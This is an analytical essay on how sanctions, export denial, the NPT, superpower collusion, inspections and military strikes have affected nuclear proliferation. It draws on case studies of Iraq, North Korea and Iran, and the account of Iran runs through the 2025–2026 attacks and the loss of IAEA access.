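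In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws that required the government to cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or plutonium extraction technology without accepting strict safeguards. The results look poor. In a roundtable, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss a count in which American sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases, or 14%.

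The political scientist Nicholas Miller, who made that count, thinks it misses most of the effect. He argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that leaders consider the likely punishment before they start a programme. Those with the most to lose never begin, so Washington never has to punish them. The governments that go ahead have decided that they want the bomb even if they are punished for it. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the roundtable, compares this to traffic laws, which you can't judge by counting speeding tickets because most of the effect is on people who don't speed.

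Suppose 50 governments would like a bomb, and the threat of sanctions persuades 40 of them not to try. The other 10 start programmes, the United States imposes sanctions on all 10, and one gives up its programme. The success rate among sanctioned governments is 10%, but the threat and the sanctions together stopped 41 of the 50.

Miller's explanation requires the threat to be believable and the target to depend on the United States for trade, aid or defence. Using data from 1950 to 2000, he found that dependent countries became less likely to start weapons programmes after the late 1970s. The countries that did start were mostly isolated and had little to lose. South Korea and Taiwan started programmes despite being highly dependent, but they did so before the new laws, when they had no strong reason to expect sanctions, so the threats took them by surprise and worked.

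The timing is also a problem for Miller. Fuhrmann points out that the NPT took effect in 1970, only six years before Miller's date for the change in American policy. Miller controlled for whether each country had joined the treaty, and his result held. But the treaty may also have made weapons programmes riskier for members and non-members alike, by giving governments an agreed basis for punishing violations. His before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from that of the American laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began restricting exports in the same years.

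American threats also lose force when Washington needs the country it is threatening. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan, and Washington wanted Pakistan's help. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said his government still objected to the nuclear programme, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". A large aid package followed in 1981. In Coe's view, such rewards failed to restrain Pakistan because it expected to get them whether or not it stopped.

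### Refusing to sell

The United States also tried to stop countries from buying what they needed for a weapons programme. According to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, fewer countries can obtain the materials and technology when the suppliers act as a cartel. In 1978, for example, under American pressure, France backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium extraction plant. Pakistan then relied on centrifuges, which it built from designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from a Dutch company and parts bought from firms in several countries. Suppliers could withhold one large plant much more easily than thousands of small components. South Korea lost its French plant in much the same way and had no comparable alternative, but it also depended on American troops, so we can't say that denial alone stopped it.

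Withholding nuclear technology gives the United States less influence when it has less to sell. Anderson and colleagues report that construction has begun on 33 foreign-built power reactors since 2000, of which American suppliers account for four and Russia and China together account for 19. In 2014 American negotiators wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium. But Russia and Japan were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms, and the United States settled for a statement of intent.

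### Collecting signatures

American power also helps to explain why the treaty has so many members. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a 2022 book by the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, examines why countries joined the NPT and accepted later additions to it. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw, 2022) describes the four kinds of pressure Gibbons identifies: routine requests by diplomats, direct appeals from one leader to another, rewards such as nuclear assistance, and threats. These worked better on countries more deeply involved in the American-led economic and security order.

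Indonesia showed little interest in the treaty for most of the 1970s. Then it decided it wanted power reactors, which the new export rules made hard for countries outside the treaty to get. In August 1978 its research minister told parliament that joining would open the way to foreign aid and nuclear cooperation. Japan signed in 1970 but waited until 1976 to ratify, partly because some politicians in the governing party wanted to keep the option of a bomb. Before parliament began its debate, the United States restated its promise to defend Japan. Cuba stayed out until 2002, when the American official John Bolton accused it of working on biological weapons while his government was preparing to invade Iraq. Gibbons thinks that fear of an attack persuaded Cuba to join.

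American diplomats also worked hard for the 1995 vote to extend the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia wanted firmer disarmament commitments in return, and other non-aligned countries might have supported it. According to S. M. Amadae's account of the book in Craig and colleagues' roundtable, the United States persuaded South Africa not to back Indonesia's demands, and the non-aligned group split. The countries without nuclear weapons got no legally binding promises.

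Gibbons explains why states joined the treaty better than why they refrained from building bombs. Shaw objects that she doesn't distinguish the two clearly enough. The distinction matters because neither Indonesia nor Cuba was close to building a bomb when it joined, so neither signature removed an arsenal. Egypt, which worried Washington more, has resisted American pressure to accept the Additional Protocol.

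### A goal separate from containment?

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that the seemingly unrelated American policies of protecting Japan, punishing Pakistan and lobbying Indonesia were all meant to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons and to limit the damage when that failed. He calls these efforts "strategies of inhibition" and ranks them with containing the Soviet Union and opening the world economy as a main purpose of American foreign policy since 1945.

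Gavin's best evidence is how the United States treated its friends. It opposed a German and a Taiwanese bomb, though it might have welcomed both as extra strength on its own side if it had cared only about containing the Soviet Union. It had likewise stopped sharing atomic information with Britain in 1946. Gavin thinks American leaders wanted to avoid nuclear attack and keep their freedom of action, since any country with a bomb, even an ally, could resist them. Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz found that when prevention failed, the United States pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan not to test or announce their weapons.

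The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, thinks Gavin makes American policy look too consistent. In the late 1950s the Eisenhower administration shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and American control over some of those weapons became dangerously loose. Nuti believes the priority changed in the 1960s because the Soviet Union became able to strike American cities, which meant a nuclear-armed ally could start a war that would destroy the United States. On this account, the United States fought the spread of the bomb to manage its rivalry with Moscow, and when the two aims conflicted, as in Pakistan, the rivalry usually came first.

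Julia Macdonald worries instead that Gavin's concept of inhibition is too broad. His list of inhibition strategies includes alliances, arms sales, civilian nuclear aid, sanctions, treaties and even the deployment of American nuclear weapons in allied countries. If giving an ally access to nuclear weapons and threatening to abandon it both count as inhibition, it is hard to say what wouldn't. Historians can partly answer this by looking for the motive in government records, as Gavin does. Those records are strong evidence that American leaders wanted to stop the spread of the bomb, but weaker evidence of how many countries would have built one if Washington had not tried.

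### What did joining the treaty change?

Supporters of the NPT think it restrains its members in two ways. Inspections make a secret programme more likely to be discovered. Membership also gives some people inside a country, such as the operators of its power plants, a reason to oppose cheating, because they would lose foreign fuel and equipment. Sceptics reply that countries join because they have already decided against the bomb, in which case the treaty is not the cause of their restraint.

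Simply comparing a treaty's members with non-members can be misleading, as an imaginary treaty with no effect shows. Suppose 80 countries have no interest in the bomb and all of them join. Another 20 want one, and only four of these join. Half of those four start a programme, as do half of the other 16.

| | Members | Members that start a programme | Non-members | Non-members that start a programme |
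|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interested | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| All | 84 | 2 (2%) | 16 | 8 (50%) |

In this hypothetical example, non-members are about 20 times as likely as members to start a programme, even though the treaty changed nobody's behaviour. The treaty's apparent effect disappears when we compare only the countries interested in the bomb, because half of them start a programme whether or not they are members. But real governments don't reveal whether they are interested.

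Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in a 2016 study covering 1970 to 2000. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, they treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched members with very similar non-members, to avoid comparing a country that had strong reasons to want a bomb with one that had none. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

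The treaty's estimated effect is large, so only a large error could explain it away. If the treaty did nothing and only countries that secretly wanted the bomb pursued it, such countries would have to be nearly six times as common among the non-members as among the members matched with them. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggest that any factor they missed would have to be very influential to reverse their result. But a desire for the bomb could be that influential, and governments have every reason to hide it.

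Other studies are less encouraging. Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The findings differ partly because few countries have ever tried to build a bomb and nobody knows exactly when some of them started. Changing the date of one or two programmes can change a study's result.

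CSIS doubts that better data would settle the question and suggests that statistics may be unable to answer it, though it considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the best attempt so far. Some countries joined the treaty with no interest in the bomb. Others wanted one but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to gain nuclear trade, and then found inspections too hard to evade. Still others joined under one government and regretted it under the next, when leaving would have exposed their plans. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but the data don't distinguish among the three. An ideal experiment would assign membership at random, which no one can do.

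Detailed histories can help where statistics fail, because they sometimes show what leaders wanted. South Korea and Taiwan were both working on a bomb around the time they ratified the treaty, so the claim that only uninterested countries join is false. But Washington pressed both of them so hard that we can learn little from their restraint about what the treaty would have achieved alone. Washington could not stop North Korea. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty was valuable even in this case, because its inspections helped to expose the programme. The inspections did not restrain North Korea, but they gave other governments more warning than the world had before the Soviet test of 1949 or the Chinese test of 1964.

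### A cartel that needed volunteers

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that neither the treaty nor American power could have limited the spread of the bomb without the other, and that the Soviet Union mattered almost as much as the United States.

They argue that the superpowers did better by colluding to stop everyone else from getting the bomb. Each might have liked its own allies to have the bomb and the other's to go without. But if the United States let its allies build bombs, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do the same. Kennedy worried, for example, that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons. Neither superpower would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed them, as France had shown by defying Washington and China by defying Moscow.

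They could not afford to coerce everyone, however. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose *n* countries could build a bomb, a share *s* of them comply willingly, coercing each of the others costs a superpower *c*, and stopping the spread is worth *V* to it. Enforcement pays only if

(1 − *s*)*nc* < *V*, which means *s* > 1 − *V*/(*nc*).

The table assumes 40 capable countries and makes success worth ten times what it costs one superpower to coerce a single country alone.

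| Who enforces | Cost to a superpower for each country coerced | Number of refusals at which enforcement stops paying | Share that must comply willingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two superpowers split the cost | Half | 20 | More than 50% |
| One superpower alone | Full | 10 | More than 75% |
| One superpower, while its rival helps the countries it coerces | Double | 5 | More than 87.5% |

Willing compliance depends in turn on enforcement. Many governments would prefer that nobody in their region had the bomb, but would not accept a neighbour being the only one to have it. They will stay out of the race if they expect the superpowers to stop that neighbour. If the superpowers let a few determined countries go ahead, some governments that had complied willingly will change their minds. The superpowers will then have more countries to coerce, and enforcement may become too difficult to sustain.

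The history fits this account. American and Soviet diplomats worked out much of the NPT's text in private before presenting it to the other negotiators. When Washington pressured South Korea and Taiwan, Moscow did not offer them help. In August 1977 the Soviet government told the Americans that its satellites had spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Washington confirmed the finding, several Western governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the site. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for their predictions.

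Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded, but he thinks they did so less because of disobedient allies than to avoid a nuclear war with each other. He also thinks the Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany. In his account, the treaty was still a joint project of two rivals.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, comparing members with non-members understates the treaty's effect. The superpowers also pressed countries outside the treaty not to build the bomb, including South Africa, which did not join until 1991. When these countries held back, proliferation among non-members fell, and membership seemed to matter less. The model also implies that there is no clear answer to how much of the restraint came from the treaty and how much from power, because the superpowers would have had too many countries to coerce if members had not been willing, and many members would have had less reason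 to stay willing without that coercion.

### Whose advantage?

Some critics accept that the system works but object to its purpose. Campbell Craig, who introduces the 2024 roundtable, notes that many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America see it as a scam to keep the world divided between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". Amadae argues that the system fits an American strategy of military dominance. A country that plans to win or threaten a nuclear war benefits from facing as few nuclear opponents as possible. She adds that the United States often asks countries to give up the bomb without guaranteeing their security in return, and she counts the 2003 Iraq war among the policy's harms.

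Later events have strengthened the complaint about security. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances that its borders would be respected, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. Neither country had a promise of defence like South Korea's.

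Gavin largely agrees with the critics that American leaders acted out of self-interest. But a policy that serves American power can also benefit others. Egypt and Indonesia are safer if their neighbours have no nuclear weapons, whatever Washington's reasons. Gibbons thinks the inequality could eventually make countries less willing to comply. She tells her critics that the United States did not need progress on disarmament to get what it wanted in the past, but that charges of hypocrisy will do more damage as American power declines. Miller is not sure why governments that tolerated the bargain for 50 years should stop now. So far the evidence favours Miller, since the main protest, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, has not led its members to leave the NPT.

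### Can the rules outlast the power behind them?

Economists and political scientists had a version of this argument about trade before they applied it to the bomb. In 1973 the economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a leader, since Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin helped develop the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and orderly system needs one dominant state. Such a state gains so much from order that it will maintain it even when others contribute nothing. The theory predicts that the rules will decay as the dominant state declines.

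Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about trade, money and oil. He agreed that a dominant state makes it much easier to create international institutions, but he thought cooperation could last well after that state's power had declined, because other states would often have reasons to keep the institutions going. Institutions provide information about who is complying, make new agreements easier to negotiate, and put governments' reputations at stake. They would also be harder to replace than to maintain.

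The NPT's history in the 1990s gives Keohane limited support. The treaty grew stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, with China and France joining in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. CSIS takes this as a sign that something besides superpower collusion holds the treaty together. This history shows that the treaty did not need two superpowers, but because the United States was at the height of its power in those years, it can't show whether the treaty could have done without American dominance.

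The period since about 2010 is a better test, though the change in power is still incomplete. Anderson and colleagues report that, measured by what money buys in each country, China's share of world output rose from 3.2% in 1990 to 19% in 2021, while the American share fell from 20% to 16%. No country has left the NPT since about 2010, but its members have found it much harder to improve the rules. At the 2010 review conference, American officials proposed making withdrawal more difficult, but China and Russia did not support the idea. Keohane would predict roughly this, because keeping an institution is easier than building one.

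His theory is less reassuring about enforcement. A government can retaliate against cheating on a trade agreement the following year, but it may discover a neighbour's bomb too late to respond, so it needs more confidence that someone will act in time. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, which Gibbons co-wrote, warns that the treaty succeeded in a world with one or two leading powers and may not do as well with several.

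Cooperation among those powers has already declined. For years after the Cold War, Russia and China supported sanctions on North Korea and Iran, though they often wanted milder ones. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, that support weakened after the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Russia's largely collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia now buys weapons from North Korea and Iran and shares technology with them. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. China buys much more Iranian oil than it did before 2020. In the calculation above, the United States has moved from the first row of the table towards the third, where a rival makes coercion harder.

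The United States has also contributed to the breakdown. The Quincy Institute cites the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as one reason for Russian and Chinese distrust. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing New START's limits for another year and threatened to resume nuclear testing.

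Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that countries willing to comply need watching as well as defiant ones. South Korea could build a bomb quickly, and it now has reason to doubt that anyone will disarm its nuclear-armed neighbour. Polls have found about 70% support among South Koreans for having their own bomb. In April 2023 the South Korean government reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT, and in return the United States promised to consult it more closely about nuclear planning and to send nuclear-capable forces there more often. Anderson and colleagues see this as Washington having to offer more for the same restraint. That July an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles docked at Busan, the first such visit in about four decades.

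## What happened where both inspections and force were tried?

Iraq, North Korea and Iran each had much the same government and enemies while outsiders tried first one approach and then another. Comparing the approaches within each country therefore leaves fewer differences uncontrolled than comparing one country with another. All three countries joined the NPT and then broke its safeguards rules. Iraq ended up without a bomb, and North Korea has about 60. Iran has no known bomb, but inspectors can't say where its enriched uranium is.

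### Osirak and the programme that followed

In the 1970s France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak, for a site at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started up.

Iraq's Osirak reactor would have been a poor source of bomb material. It was under IAEA safeguards, its design did not suit plutonium production, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had cheated. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, concludes that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain experience that it could later use to run a larger one without inspectors.

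*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Within months Saddam released a physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to lead the work. Jafar's team chose uranium and relied mainly on a method the Americans had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned. Large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 separates because it curves more tightly. The method is very inefficient, but much of it was public knowledge and few export controls covered the parts. Ten years later, despite what Braut-Hegghammer calls gross inefficiencies, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

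Saddam had other reasons to want nuclear weapons, including the war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, so Iraq's programme might have grown even without the Israeli attack. But the attack clearly did not end the programme, and it moved the work to places that inspectors did not visit.

### What the inspectors found

Iraq's nuclear sites were bombed again in the 1991 Gulf War, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air campaign began, and inspectors later identified more than 20.

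The bombing did stop one plan that inspectors had missed. In the autumn of 1990 Iraq was preparing to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel in its research reactors. The IAEA checked this fuel about every six months, and in November 1990 it found everything in place. In January 1991 air raids on Tuwaitha wrecked the laboratory where Iraqi engineers meant to process the fuel. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

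In April 1991 the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms that gave inspectors powers far beyond those in any ordinary safeguards agreement. They could go anywhere, question anyone and destroy what they found. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Iraq resisted. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. In September they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about bomb design. But by early 1994 the IAEA had supervised the demolition of the main weapons design centre and sent the last highly enriched fuel out of the country.

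These inspections eliminated a programme that bombing had only damaged. But they were hardly an alternative to force. Iraq let the inspectors in because it had lost a war, and it could not sell oil freely until they were satisfied.

Force had won the inspectors access to Iraq, but a later bombing campaign ended that access. In December 1998, after Iraq had again restricted the inspectors, they left the country and American and British aircraft bombed it for four days. Iraq then kept the inspectors out for almost four years. Soon after the bombing, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, which gave some support to his complaint that the inspectors were spies.

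### A war over weapons that no longer existed

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, as American troops gathered around the country. They visited sites that Western intelligence had named and found no revived nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council. He added that aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for centrifuges, were probably for rockets, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

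ElBaradei was right. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team of more than a thousand people, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. He had hoped to revive it once sanctions were gone, but had made no organised attempt to do so.

A finding of nothing could not persuade governments that were already certain. Suppose three months of inspections had a 70% chance of exposing a revived programme if there was one. Someone who began with even odds and then heard that inspectors had found nothing should reduce the chance of a programme to 23%:

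(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

Someone who was 95% sure at the start should still be 85% sure afterwards. Iraq had also made its innocence hard to prove by secretly destroying banned weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. Saddam did not mind if Iran thought he still had some.

The invasion also affected other countries' choices, in different directions. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran stopped its organised weapons work in autumn 2003 under international pressure. Libya gave up its programme that December, after secret talks that had begun before the invasion. North Korea's government said Iraq had shown that disarming through inspections invites war.

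### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA tested the claim with samples from the plant at Yongbyon. Separation removes americium from plutonium. More americium then forms at a known rate as one plutonium isotope decays, so its proportion shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several operations over about three years. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it admitted, and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

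In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected that North Korea had hidden waste from this work. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that made it impossible to work out how much plutonium the reactor had already made. The inspectors had detected the cheating from specks of dust, but they could not find the material or make North Korea hand it over.

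President Bill Clinton's government considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. An airstrike could probably have destroyed it, but North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, some within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a new Korean war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Israel had faced no comparable retaliation from Iraq after bombing a reactor there in 1981. An attack on Yongbyon also could not have removed the plutonium that North Korea had already separated, because nobody knew where it was.

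Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor, its plutonium extraction plant and the construction of two larger reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the frozen plants and the 8,000 rods. In return, an American-led group would build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the reactors were ready.

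The freeze held for eight years. The two larger reactors would have made enough plutonium for perhaps 30 bombs a year, but they were only half-built and decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. Braut-Hegghammer's brief cites the agreement as evidence that engagement contains a determined state better than isolation does. That holds for the plutonium, but the agreement put off the question of what North Korea had made before 1992 and gave inspectors no right to search for plants elsewhere. In the late 1990s North Korea bought centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. The Americans were also slow, and work on the promised reactors was years behind schedule.

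In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea about the enrichment work and believed they had heard an admission, which North Korea later denied making. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals, covered the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, enough for about five bombs, and exploded its first device on 9 October 2006.

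Ending the agreement removed the stronger restraint, on the fuel rods, because the weaker one, on enrichment, had failed. The rods could supply a bomb within months, whereas enrichment was still years from producing one. Defenders of the American decision say there was no point in paying a government that was cheating. But the United States had no military plan to replace the agreement. It was preparing to invade Iraq, South Korea opposed an attack, and North Korea might already have had a bomb or two.

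### A year's warning in Iran

Iran's enrichment programme became public in 2002, and years of sanctions did not stop it. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, although an embargo had cut its oil exports by roughly half. Israel was threatening to bomb the enrichment plants. Under this pressure, Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit the programme, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The United States made a large concession by accepting that Iran could keep enriching uranium.

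| | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% for 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg of uranium gas (203 kg of uranium) for 15 years | 9,875 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104 for 10 years, with 5,060 of them enriching | More than 20,000 |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | At least a year, for 10 years | Probably under a week |

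Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon once it decided to. The negotiators aimed for a year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* explains, and a rough calculation shows how the limits combined to provide it. Engineers measure enrichment in units of separative work:

work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

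*P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of product, waste and starting material, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the proportions of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of work if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Using the stock Iran could keep would have reduced this to about 4,400 units. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 and would have needed close to a year. Engineers would also have needed time to rearrange the machines.

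The Iran nuclear deal let inspectors see more than ordinary safeguards do. They monitored the workshops that made centrifuges and tracked uranium from the mine, so a hidden plant would have needed secret supplies of both centrifuges and uranium. Iran sent almost all its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran twice held slightly more heavy water than the deal allowed, and corrected this both times.

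President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. He expected harder sanctions to produce a better agreement. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began breaking them, exceeding the 300 kg cap on its enriched uranium stockpile in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors. That April it began enriching uranium to 60%, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel.

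Pressure without an agreement now made things worse. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that when the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran responded by announcing that it would quadruple its output of uranium enriched to 60%. The stock grew by about half in the three months to May 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* Its size matters because enrichment gets easier as it goes on. Making enough 90% uranium for a bomb takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, but only about 60 from 60% uranium. A hidden plant with 175 of Iran's newer centrifuges, each doing about five units a year, would need six years starting from natural uranium, but could finish in less than a month starting from 60%.

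### The attacks since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the United States used its largest conventional bomb in war for the first time, against the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. It also reports that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, writes that shortly before the attacks the agency reported no credible sign of an organised weapons programme, though it had never received believable answers about Iran's past work.

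Trump declared the enrichment plants "completely and totally obliterated". On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and their stated aims again included stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) reports that some members of Congress asked why a second operation was necessary, while others pointed to Iranian efforts to rebuild. The war interrupted indirect talks between the United States and Iran. IAEA head Rafael Grossi had advised on verification at a round in Geneva two days before the attack.

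The second war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire, and in June 2026 the two sides agreed on a memorandum that halted most of the fighting, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* lists continuing strikes over alleged violations. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the memorandum would require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a waiver of sanctions, but there is still no final settlement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) quotes an official estimate that the operations had cost the United States $38 billion by August.

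Inspectors can now see very little of Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium at the time of the first attack at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. The 60% material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can't say how much of the total still exists, where it is or how enriched it is now. It also can't say how many centrifuges Iran has, because inspectors lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make and test them, and in June 2025 to the enrichment plants.

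The agency also does not know what happened to Iran's newest enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any uranium, and said in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

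In the latest quarter, the only Iranian site that inspectors visited was Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Elsewhere the IAEA depends on satellite images, which can't show what is inside a tunnel or a lorry. Early in 2026, the images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association found no evidence that Iran was digging the uranium out before the February attacks, and thinks most of it is probably still there.

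Iran and the Western governments disagree about who ended the inspections. At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November 2026, Iran's ambassador argued that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency could not demand access to bombed sites while it refused to condemn the bombing (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle prevents it.

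The attacks stopped the inspections, and the agency withdrew its staff for their safety. But Iran has chosen to keep them out since then. In June 2026 it was still keeping inspectors out of ten undamaged facilities, including a research reactor in Tehran, as well as the ruined ones. It did allow them into Bushehr, although explosions in March had damaged a building about 350 metres from the reactor. According to Rauf, Russia had insisted on inspections there to meet the terms of its own nuclear cooperation with Iran. Iran can evidently admit inspectors in dangerous conditions when it has a strong enough reason.

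Inspectors also lost some access because of diplomatic pressure. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards inspecting the bombed sites. The UN sanctions returned later that month, and in November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Iran then cancelled the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

### Time gained, knowledge lost

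The table shows separately how each measure affected a country's ability to build a bomb, its desire for one, and outsiders' knowledge of its programme.

| Measure | Effect on capability | Effect on intent | Effect on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iraq** | | | |
| Israeli strike, 1981 | Destroyed a reactor; Iraq took a slower route | Set off a secret weapons programme | Work moved out of inspectors' sight |
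| War, then inspections under sanctions, 1991–98 | Ended the programme | Saddam postponed his ambition | Very good until 1998, then poor |
| Invasion, 2003 | No programme left to destroy | Removed Saddam | Confirmed the inspectors' findings |
| **North Korea** | | | |
| Freeze, 1994–2002 | No new plutonium; two large reactors never finished | Did not end interest in a bomb | Good at frozen plants, poor elsewhere |
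| End of oil shipments, 2002 | Plutonium for about five bombs, then a test in 2006 | Hardened, or removed a reason to wait | North Korea expelled the inspectors |
| **Iran** | | | |
| Deal, from 2015 | Raised breakout time to about a year | No sign of organised weapons work | The best inspectors ever had there |
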